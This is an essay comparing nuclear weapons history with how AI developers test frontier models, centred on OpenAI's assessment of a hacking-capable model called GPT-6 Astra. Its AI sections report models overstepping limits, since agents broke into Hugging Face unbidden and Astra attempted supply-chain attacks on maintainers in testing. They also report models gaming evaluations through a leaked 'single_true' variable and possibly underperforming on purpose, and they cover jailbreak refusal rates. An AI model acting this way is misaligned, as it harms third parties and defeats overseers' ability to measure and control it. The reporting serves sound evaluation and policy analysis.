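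### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The most extreme unintended risk of nuclear weapons work was the end of life on Earth. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. He wondered whether they might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, powers the sun. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously and ordered calculations, which indicated that the air would not ignite. Fermi jokingly took bets on the question before the Trinity test, but physicists already knew by then that ignition was impossible, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

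The fullest surviving version of the argument dates from August 1946, a year after the test, so it may not match the earlier reasoning exactly. Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin reasoned that a fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. They then asked whether hot air does this at any temperature.

Energy comes in when two nitrogen nuclei collide and react. Suppose each cubic centimetre of air holds *n* nitrogen nuclei, each nucleus presents a target of area *σ*, the nuclei approach each other at an average speed *v*, and each reaction releases an energy *Q*. The energy gained per nucleus per second is then

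½ *n σ v Q*

with the half because every reaction uses up two nuclei. Nobody had measured *σ* for this reaction, so the three physicists chose a value that exaggerated the danger. They took the full geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, as though every collision caused a reaction. For *Q* they used 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit suited to the energies of single nuclei). Air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, and at a temperature of some 12 billion degrees they approach each other at about 5.9 × 10⁸ centimetres per second. Multiplying this out gives a gain of 0.42 MeV per nucleus every millionth of a second.

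The losses come from electrons, which have broken free of their atoms in air this hot and give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they carry energy out of the heated region. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature, even with their exaggerated *σ*.

The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, which they called the "only disquieting feature". At around 100 billion degrees, the losses were less than three times the gains. But to sustain a reaction, a bomb would have to heat a volume of air large enough for the fast particles to deposit their energy inside it. They considered a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it to that temperature would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of material, whereas a bomb contains only kilograms of material and fissions only part of it. In a larger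 fireball, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

The three physicists still allowed for a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and wrote that the complexity of the argument "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, did that work in 1979 and ruled out ignition of both the air and the oceans. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever exploded.

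People foresaw the catastrophe Teller worried about and checked whether it could happen before they ran the experiment. They could check because they only had to compare two rates, and could use a pessimistic guess for what they had not measured. AI developers have no comparable equation for predicting the abilities that a training run will produce.

### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, a calculation did go badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion, at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists had predicted that the test, code-named Castle Bravo, would yield 6 to 7 megatons. It yielded 15, and is still the largest US nuclear explosion. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.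 The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. The fusion fuel contained both lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers supposedly counted on lithium-6 and treated lithium-7 as inert, which it was not. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* and Bostrom both blame the lithium in the fuel, and Bostrom writes that lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6.

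This explanation is almost certainly wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that scientists at Los Alamos recalculated the test with modern computer programs and found that lithium-7 had not contributed very significantly to the yield. The result surprised them, so they asked the rival laboratory at Livermore for an independent check, which gave similar results. The explanation probably lasted because it is partly true. Physicists in early 1954 knew little about lithium-7, and their figure for how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July of that year. But this gap in their knowledge does not show that lithium-7 caused the error. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the cause was mistaken assumptions about how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they think the real reason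 may never be fully understood.

The evidence for the new account of Castle Bravo is strong, although outsiders can't repeat the calculation without access to classified information. The new account makes the test a more worrying precedent, because it means that some of the best weapons physicists in the world were wrong about the yield by a factor of more than two and that seventy years later their successors still cannot say why. The old account had a clear lesson, which was to check for missing reactions.

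The Castle Bravo scientists meant to build and explode a hydrogen bomb, but they did not intend the explosion to be so large or to harm people downwind. The nearest parallel in AI is a developer who expects a new model to be better at hacking and is surprised by how much better it is.

### Chain reactions that started by mistake

Other accidents in nuclear weapons work involved unintended nuclear reactions. In a *criticality accident*, someone brings too much fissile material together, or arranges it in the wrong shape, and *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, rises above 1. The burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby within days or weeks.

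The material does not explode like a bomb, because the reaction soon shuts itself down. Heat from fission makes metal expand and liquid form bubbles, so more neutrons escape without hitting a nucleus and *k* falls below 1 again. A nuclear explosion requires *k* to rise far above 1 before the heat can stop the reaction, which is difficult to achieve even deliberately.

The first fatal accident came within weeks of Trinity. Scientists at Los Alamos were measuring how close a plutonium core was to criticality by gradually surrounding it with material that reflects neutrons back into it. Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation this way on 21 August 1945, and Louis Slotin received one from the same core the following May. In an earlier experiment at the laboratory, the physicist Robert Wilson had discovered that a stack of material was much closer to going critical than the people assembling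 it realised. According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014), he complained furiously to Oppenheimer, but had to leave for the Trinity site the next day and let the matter drop. He later believed that he might have saved both men. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice*, the laboratory moved such experiments to remote control only after Slotin's death, with the scientists about a quarter of a mile away.

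*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan et al., 2000) describes 60 accidents in several countries. Thirty-eight occurred in experiments or research reactors, where the staff were approaching criticality on purpose. The other 22 occurred in plants that processed fissile material, where criticality was never supposed to happen. The plant accidents killed nine people, and three survivors lost limbs. None damaged any equipment, and only one exposed members of the public to a measurable radiation dose, which was well below the annual limit for plant workers.

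Two accidents at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium and uranium plant, are typical of how unintended chain reactions came about. In December 1965 an operator telephoned the plant's laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726, which was 44%, but was mistakenly given the figure for batch 1826 and wrote down 0.32%. The operator then loaded over seven times the permitted amount of uranium into a tank. The chain reaction started and died away eleven times before an engineer dropped in a ball of crumpled cadmium foil, which absorbs neutrons. Nobody was seriously hurt. Three years later, workers in another building were pouring plutonium solution into an improvised container when it went critical. Everyone evacuated, but the shift supervisor then tricked a radiation officer into leaving the area, went back in alone and apparently tried to empty the container, which set off a larger burst. He died about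 a month later.

That last burst involved about 10¹⁷ fissions, which release enough heat to bring ten litres of room-temperature water nearly to the boil. A bomb that fissions half a kilogram of uranium releases more than ten million times as much. McLaughlin and colleagues compare criticality accidents to small chemical explosions on a laboratory bench, which endanger the workers and hardly anyone else. The comparison would not hold for large power reactors, which their review leaves out. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began with a runaway chain reaction. The reactor did not explode like a bomb, but it contaminated much of Europe.

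Each of the 22 plant accidents had several causes, chiefly human error. Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one accident a year. The rate later fell to about one a decade. Training and better procedures helped, and so did replacing wide tanks with narrow ones. So many neutrons escape from a narrow tank that a chain reaction is much harder to start, even if a worker misreads a label.

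### If the bomb had been easy to make

Fissile material is hard to produce because of how nuclei happen to behave, and no physicist in 1933 could have known it would be hard. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

In Bostrom's hypothetical, Szilard would have had to keep the bomb-making method secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop work he would have had to hint at the reason. A government that believed him could ban nuclear physics, but thousands of excluded physicists would then wonder why. Once the method became known, the authorities could try to confiscate glass and batteries and search people's homes, while extortionists, fanatics and the merely curious destroyed cities. Bostrom considers this the optimistic scenario; in the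 pessimistic one, societies collapse until nobody can build a bomb from what remains.

He generalises this into the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He describes the present system as one in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have very diverse motives, a few of them murderous.

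Even if only one person in ten million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 such people. A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom thinks civilisation might survive if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, but probably not if the same effort could produce a disease that kills billions.

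Bombs that are easy to make are dangerous because people would use them on purpose. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies that cause devastation by accident. In his illustration, if air had been flammable, and the physicists had overlooked this as easily as their successors misjudged the yield of Castle Bravo in 1954, the Trinity test would have ended life on Earth in 1945. The corrected history of Castle Bravo contradicts his account of the lithium, but his point still holds because the predicted yield was badly wrong.

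Bostrom counts a disaster as accidental only if people would have gone ahead even without rivals, because they sincerely underestimated the danger. Suppose the calculations had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and ten more years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb. If the atmosphere had then ignited, nobody would have wanted it, but Bostrom would attribute the disaster at least partly to the race. The same distinction applies to an AI company that releases a model it has doubts about because a competitor is about to release one.

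The thought experiment shows convincingly that an easy bomb would be terrible, but it gives much less reason to think that something like it could be discovered. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Because the hypothesis sets no date, no length of peaceful progress could refute it, which makes it a poor guide to how worried anyone should be about the next few decades.

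History also counts against his view more than he allows. He attributes humanity's survival so far to luck. The absence of extinction proves little, because people can only look back on a past in which they survived. But his threshold is far below extinction. An invention that killed 15% of humanity would leave billions of people to write about it, and he finds no civilisation that its own inventions have destroyed. That record is evidence, though it comes mostly from centuries when great destruction required great resources, and it would be a poor guide to a technology that removed that requirement.

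Bostrom's proposed remedy is the hardest part of his argument to accept. He argues that protecting the world against every invention of this kind would take constant worldwide surveillance, which in some scenarios would have to exist before the invention did. People would give up freedom, and risk a tyranny nobody could overthrow, to guard against a danger they could not yet identify. He does not claim that his argument settles whether this would be worth it. The economist Robin Hanson, who admires his work, writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Bostrom has for years tended to point out future problems that more governance could help with. Examples chosen that way will include few of the disasters caused by powerful governments.

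### Precedents for an accidental weapon

The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the warning that AI research could produce a weapon by accident. Scientists discovered fission, which had enormous destructive potential, while looking for something else, and laboratories had produced it for years without recognising it. But nobody in this history built a finished weapon unintentionally. The first bombs took the work of half a million people. Castle Bravo was a deliberate weapon that exploded with more force than expected, and the criticality accidents in weapons work released far too little energy to count as bombs.

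The history of the bomb is reassuring only to the extent that AI weapons also require a long and expensive stage between discovery and weapon, like uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge. Nuclear weapons still require such a stage, and biological weapons require laboratory work that is easier to hide, but software attacks have almost no equivalent. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit overnight when engineers asked for one. The exploit was still a weapon that someone wanted, but typing a request is a much smaller obstacle than building an enrichment plant, and it gives governments far less time to notice.

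The Hugging Face break-in has no nuclear counterpart. A plutonium accident requires a person to put the material in the wrong place, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Evidence about this kind of unintended action has to come from AI systems rather than from the history of the bomb.

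## Testing a trained model for abilities nobody planned

### What compute predicts

Before the Trinity test, physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the air. AI developers can also calculate something before a training run, but not which dangerous abilities the run will produce. They can forecast the average error the finished model will make when it predicts the next word. This error falls smoothly as compute rises, roughly as

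*L* = *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ

where *L* is the average error, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that developers estimate from small, cheap runs. Early measurements on language models put *b* at about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89.

A model's average error can barely change even when one of its abilities improves greatly. Suppose that predicting one word in every million requires knowing how to exploit a web browser, and that a model without this knowledge has an error of 10 on each of those words. If the model learned to predict them perfectly, its average error would fall by 0.00001 from around 2, which is too little for anyone to notice. The formula also leaves out the later stage of training, in which developers reward working solutions.

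Nate Soares, who argues that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone, described AIs on the podcast Clearer Thinking as "grown rather than crafted". People can accept that description without accepting his forecast. OpenAI, for example, has a rule for testing minor model updates that turn out to be unexpectedly more capable.

### From a written definition to a decision

Developers can't predict a model's abilities, so they decide in advance how to respond if they find certain ones. A *capability threshold* is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a 2023 document, sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI includes an area only if AI could plausibly cause severe harm there, meaning thousands of people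 killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be measurable, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. The framework lists nuclear weapons only as an area for further research, partly because a bomb-maker would still need fissile material.

Each area has two levels. A model at the "High" level makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place while still developing it.

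Testers can't directly measure whether a model meets the definitions. The High level in biology, for example, means giving a novice real help in creating a known biological threat, and nobody will carry out that experiment in full. OpenAI therefore uses substitutes, including a set of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1% on them. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score that the best fifth of the experts reached, and its model GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, two of which may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology as a precaution, but acknowledges that it might change this classification after laboratory studies with real novices.

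Staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as trials run by human experts. If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how harm could happen, which safeguards would stop it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees the process.

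### The threshold and the delays

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A hardened system has extra defences that make its flaws difficult to exploit. A model also reaches this level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

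On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

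OpenAI had already stopped other work because of the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. The two sets of delays overlapped, and news reports often mention them together. OpenAI's own accounts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), let readers separate most of the delays.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Cause | When it resumed |
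|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face break-in | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reward-based training of the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the stricter security rules | Possible Critical level | Case by case; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
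| The largest planned run of reward-based training, for future versions of Astra | OpenAI gave no single cause | 28 August |

Only the delays in the third row clearly came from the threshold. The break-in would have slowed OpenAI down even if the company had never written a framework.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Astra work that met the new security rules continued. OpenAI could reply that those rules were the specification, and that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical. But it restarted the large training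 run only four days before it announced that finding. If a company can write the missing standard while most of the work continues, the rule does not require a full halt.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released it on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice. The safeguards restrict who can use the ability but do not remove it from the model. The public version refuses most offensive work. When OpenAI asked for exploits that would prove a flaw was real, Astra in its standard form completed 2.4% of the tasks. With the access OpenAI gives approved security professionals under a programme called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and add more defenders later.

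### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. It also hired Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. Irregular published its own account in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
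| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software resembling those in OpenAI's own systems | 1 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack current software and hardware, 226 challenges | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out ten long attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |

Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test of 41 known Chrome flaws that Mythos Preview had taken in the spring. The score is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI counted the best of five attempts at each flaw, and Astra's training data probably included information about some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, too late to be in Astra's training data. Astra still took control far more often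 than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test.

ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 flaws, gives a model credit only for a complete attack through the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's agents were taking this test when they broke into Hugging Face.

The most relevant evidence came from trials that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and some standard tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could step in for safety, but not offer ideas. Astra had a working attack on a web browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also attacked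 the core of a hardened operating system, and went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

Irregular's results are harder to fit to the definition. It found that Astra could exploit zero-days in databases, browsers and phones, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the browser attack it describes, the testers had switched off one of the main defences. OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat two hardened products, while the definition requires "many". Irregular may have given the model less time or used "hardened" more strictly. OpenAI's framework allows for an overall judgement, and OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious rating, so the "Critical" label reflects its judgement as much as the test results. The caution was sensible, because a model that can defeat a current browser in under two days can probably defeat other products too.

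Irregular had sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, but the models' scores didn't match that order. Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Specialists who build hacking tests apparently can't predict very well which challenges will be difficult for a model.

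### What a test can miss

Writing a working exploit in a test shows that a model can write exploits, but failing to write one is much weaker evidence that it can't. Neither Sol nor Astra solved any of Irregular's seven "Elite" challenges. If a model's true chance of solving such a challenge is *p*, the probability that it fails *n* independent challenges in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 7, this stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.35, so seven failures are compatible with a model that would succeed a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive failures. If each trial took 12 hours, as OpenAI's operating-system trial did, this would require about four years of running time, although testers could run many trials at once.

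Even 3,000 failures would only be evidence about the model as the testers set it up. Better instructions, more time, extra training or different tools might bring out an ability the test missed. OpenAI therefore calls its results a lower bound on what Astra can do.

Safety training makes test scores harder to interpret, because a refusal is scored the same as a wrong answer. On a set of 60 questions about practical knowledge in making biological weapons, Astra got 63% right, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted the 16 or so refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. For the tests of Critical ability in biology, OpenAI used a version of the model that it had trained not to refuse.

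The test may also be faulty. In one biology exercise, the model had to say which of five proteins would stick to a target. OpenAI didn't tell it that exactly one was right each time. Astra scored 0%, while picking one protein at random should have scored about 20%. A score that far below chance is a poor measure of what the model knows about proteins. OpenAI is dropping the exercise, partly because some earlier copies of its models had learned that only one answer was right from a variable name containing "single_true".

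A model might even fail on purpose, and OpenAI admits that it would probably be unable to catch Astra doing this reliably.

These weaknesses matter most where a developer relies on a low score. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical ability in biology, and OpenAI concluded that the model doesn't need Critical safeguards in that area. For each of the three new tests, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold is difficult, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that Astra is Critical at hacking, even though a mistake in biology would be harder to repair.

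### The model exists before the test

If a test shows that a trained model is dangerous, the developer can decide not to release it, but the model already exists. OpenAI's staff were already using Astra when the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities. The Hugging Face break-in also involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

OpenAI's framework partly allows for this. If the company's forecasts suggest a danger during development, it is supposed to test a copy of the model before training ends. This works best when an ability grows gradually, because if the ability grows quickly between two tests, the developer still finds out afterwards.

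Developers also keep models they never intend to sell. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its public models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for programming and producing data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic calls such models a normal part of research, but a threshold that applies only at release would not apply to them.

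By November, the gap between public and internal models was alarming employees at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. She reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The sources are anonymous and the companies have published no test results for these models, so the report is better evidence of what employees fear than of what the models can do, although these employees have used the models.

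### Developers grade themselves

OpenAI defined Critical, chose the tests, set the thresholds, judged the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough. It had a strong commercial interest in releasing Astra. Its framework lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, show that overall risk does not rise meaningfully and remain more careful than the competitor.

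In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, and that senior staff in other teams had taken over its work on biology, hacking and other subjects. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling the technology site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". TNW added the reply to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, the company said it had made only one change to the leadership. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

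OpenAI confirmed that different people lead the work on hacking, on biology and chemistry, and on self-improving AI, and said that they all report to its head of safety. The dispute is only over whether this arrangement still counts as a team. A reasonable argument for it is that people who work next to the engineers may find it easier to get a warning acted on than a separate department would. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to know whom to hold responsible. In OpenAI's favour, it announced the possible danger of Astra about a week after the supposed break-up, so somebody there could still raise the alarm.

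Honest grading requires more than announcing a danger. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out some awkward findings by independent testers, including simulated attacks on the people who maintain open-source software. OpenAI published these findings in the system card, so it would be unfair to say it hid them, but far more people read the launch announcement.

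Developers can respond differently to similar dangers. In the same month that OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. It argued that the world might be less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. Both companies may have judged their own models correctly, but outsiders can't easily tell because the companies use different thresholds and tests.

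Developers' grading of their own models is no longer entirely voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices meet a California law on frontier AI and a European code of practice. The California law requires developers to report serious incidents but does not let the state block a release.

### Physical and cognitive verification

Some critics see a problem with the testing itself, as well as with who does the grading. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing a technology, from American courts' use of software to predict reoffending to the AI companies' voluntary commitments. It rates the IAEA's system as strong on accountability because the system relies on physical measurement. An inspector can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium without being as capable as the people running the plant, but Rost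 argues that an inspector judging what an AI model can do must be as capable as the model. A test can also show that a model has an ability, but never that it lacks one. He concludes that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution without the kind of knowledge that makes it work.

The claim about absence is right, as the arithmetic of seven failures illustrates. The claim that inspectors must match the model's skill is too strong, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. For example, ExploitGym hides a secret code on the target machine, and a model that returns the code has broken in, whether or not the tester could have. A tester of modest skill can therefore confirm abilities well beyond their own. Testing is harder when the model produces nothing, or produces something that can't be checked quickly, such as a design for a new virus.

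Rost acknowledges the limits of his comparison. He rated all six cases himself, and the companies' commitments may score badly because they are voluntary, not because the models are so capable. His ratings of the United States' medical regulator also suggest that binding rules affect the scores. The regulator oversees more than 1,250 AI-based devices and does well on accountability because it can demand evidence beforehand and order recalls afterwards. But most of those devices do one narrow task, which makes them much easier to test than a general-purpose model.

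One reply to Rost is to bring in outside testers. Irregular's work on Astra shows their value, since its failure to break fully hardened targets is a check on OpenAI's account. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, tested versions of Astra from which OpenAI had removed the biological safeguards. But outsiders can test a model only if the company invites them. Britain's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra before its release, which restricted how deeply it could examine the model. Rost notes that the institute can't compel a company to hand over a model or prevent a launch. Outside testing reduces the conflict of interest, but a test that finds nothing doesn't prove that an ability is absent, whoever runs it.

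A more promising reply comes from nuclear power. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site has to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe to run. The regulator looks for gaps and can withhold permission, so a lack of evidence counts against the operator. The great advantage for AI is that a developer can assume that a model has an ability and argue that people are safe anyway, without having to prove that the ability is absent. The physicists who studied the ignition of the air did much the same when they assumed that every collision of nuclei caused a reaction. OpenAI did something similar on 7 August, when it tightened security around Astra before it knew whether the model was Critical.

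OpenAI's report on its safeguards is the nearest thing to a safety case for Astra. Its central claim is roughly that criminals can't use the public version to attack hardened systems, partly because the model refuses to help. On prompts that OpenAI designed to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten such prompts would still get through at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The argument therefore also depends on other layers, such as automated checks and limits on who gets access. OpenAI hired four companies to look for ways past the whole set of safeguards, and none found one that was serious by OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found some new tricks, which it then took steps to block.

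A developer who relies on safeguards, rather than on showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability, has to show that there is no practical way around them. The evidence is again a search that found nothing. Nuclear engineers face this problem too, but they have decades of failure records for pumps and valves, and the physics of the plant stays the same. AI developers replace their models every few months, and attackers keep inventing new methods.

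A safety case also needs a standard for how much certainty is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its own leadership decides what is sufficient. It has published only a summary of the safeguards report for Astra, partly because the full version could help attackers. A regulator could read the full version in confidence and refuse permission if the argument failed. When OpenAI released Astra, the US government's process for reviewing new models was voluntary.

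## Keeping a dangerous discovery secret

OpenAI could restrict Astra because outsiders needed the company's computers to run the model. People who make a dangerous discovery can't control its use this way, so the only protection is to keep the wrong people from learning it. Physicists tried to do this with parts of fission research in 1939 and 1940. In 2026, AI companies and the US government tried it with weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

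### Szilard's campaign

Early in 1939, physicists did not know whether a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, in New York, wanted to keep the answer out of the journals. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group was working on the same question. He warned that a chain reaction might make bombs possible and suggested that physicists might agree not to publish.

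Joliot-Curie didn't answer, and in March his group published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had just found the same thing separately in New York. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with it, and the New York physicists asked the *Physical Review*, an American journal, to hold back their papers. At the end of March Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf cabled colleagues in Britain and France to propose that everyone do the same. The British were willing. The Paris group replied that the idea was reasonable but had come too late, because the American press had already reported related work. Joliot-Curie also believed in open science and wanted to publish before his rivals. The New York physicists gave up and published, and on 22 April the Paris group printed an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, which is still more than enough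 for a chain reaction.

That same month, two pairs of German physicists wrote to their government about uranium, and one pair said it might make an explosive far more powerful than any existing one. Szilard's plan had failed because one refusal was enough to end it, and because everyone who complied risked losing credit for their work.

Censorship worked better once the war had begun. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, working in California, published the discovery of neptunium, an element that can decay into plutonium. British scientists protested that this could help Germany. By that summer the American physicist Gregory Breit had organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission. If the committee thought a paper dangerous, it asked the author to delay publication until after the war. The journal recorded the date it received the paper, so the author could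 still prove who had been first.

One withheld result may have mattered a good deal. Many reactors need a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Szilard found that very pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to keep the measurement secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that contained impurities and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which it could get only in small amounts from Norway. A published American figure would probably have exposed the mistake. But Germany spent far less on the bomb than the United States did, so the right figure might not have helped it much.

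Stopping publication could also reveal the secret. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin.

### Spies and the 1946 law

Stalin had better sources than Flyorov, since Soviet intelligence had obtained British reports on the bomb by late 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and they exploded a close copy in August 1949. Historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet program a year or two. The spies could hardly have saved it much more, because Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium.

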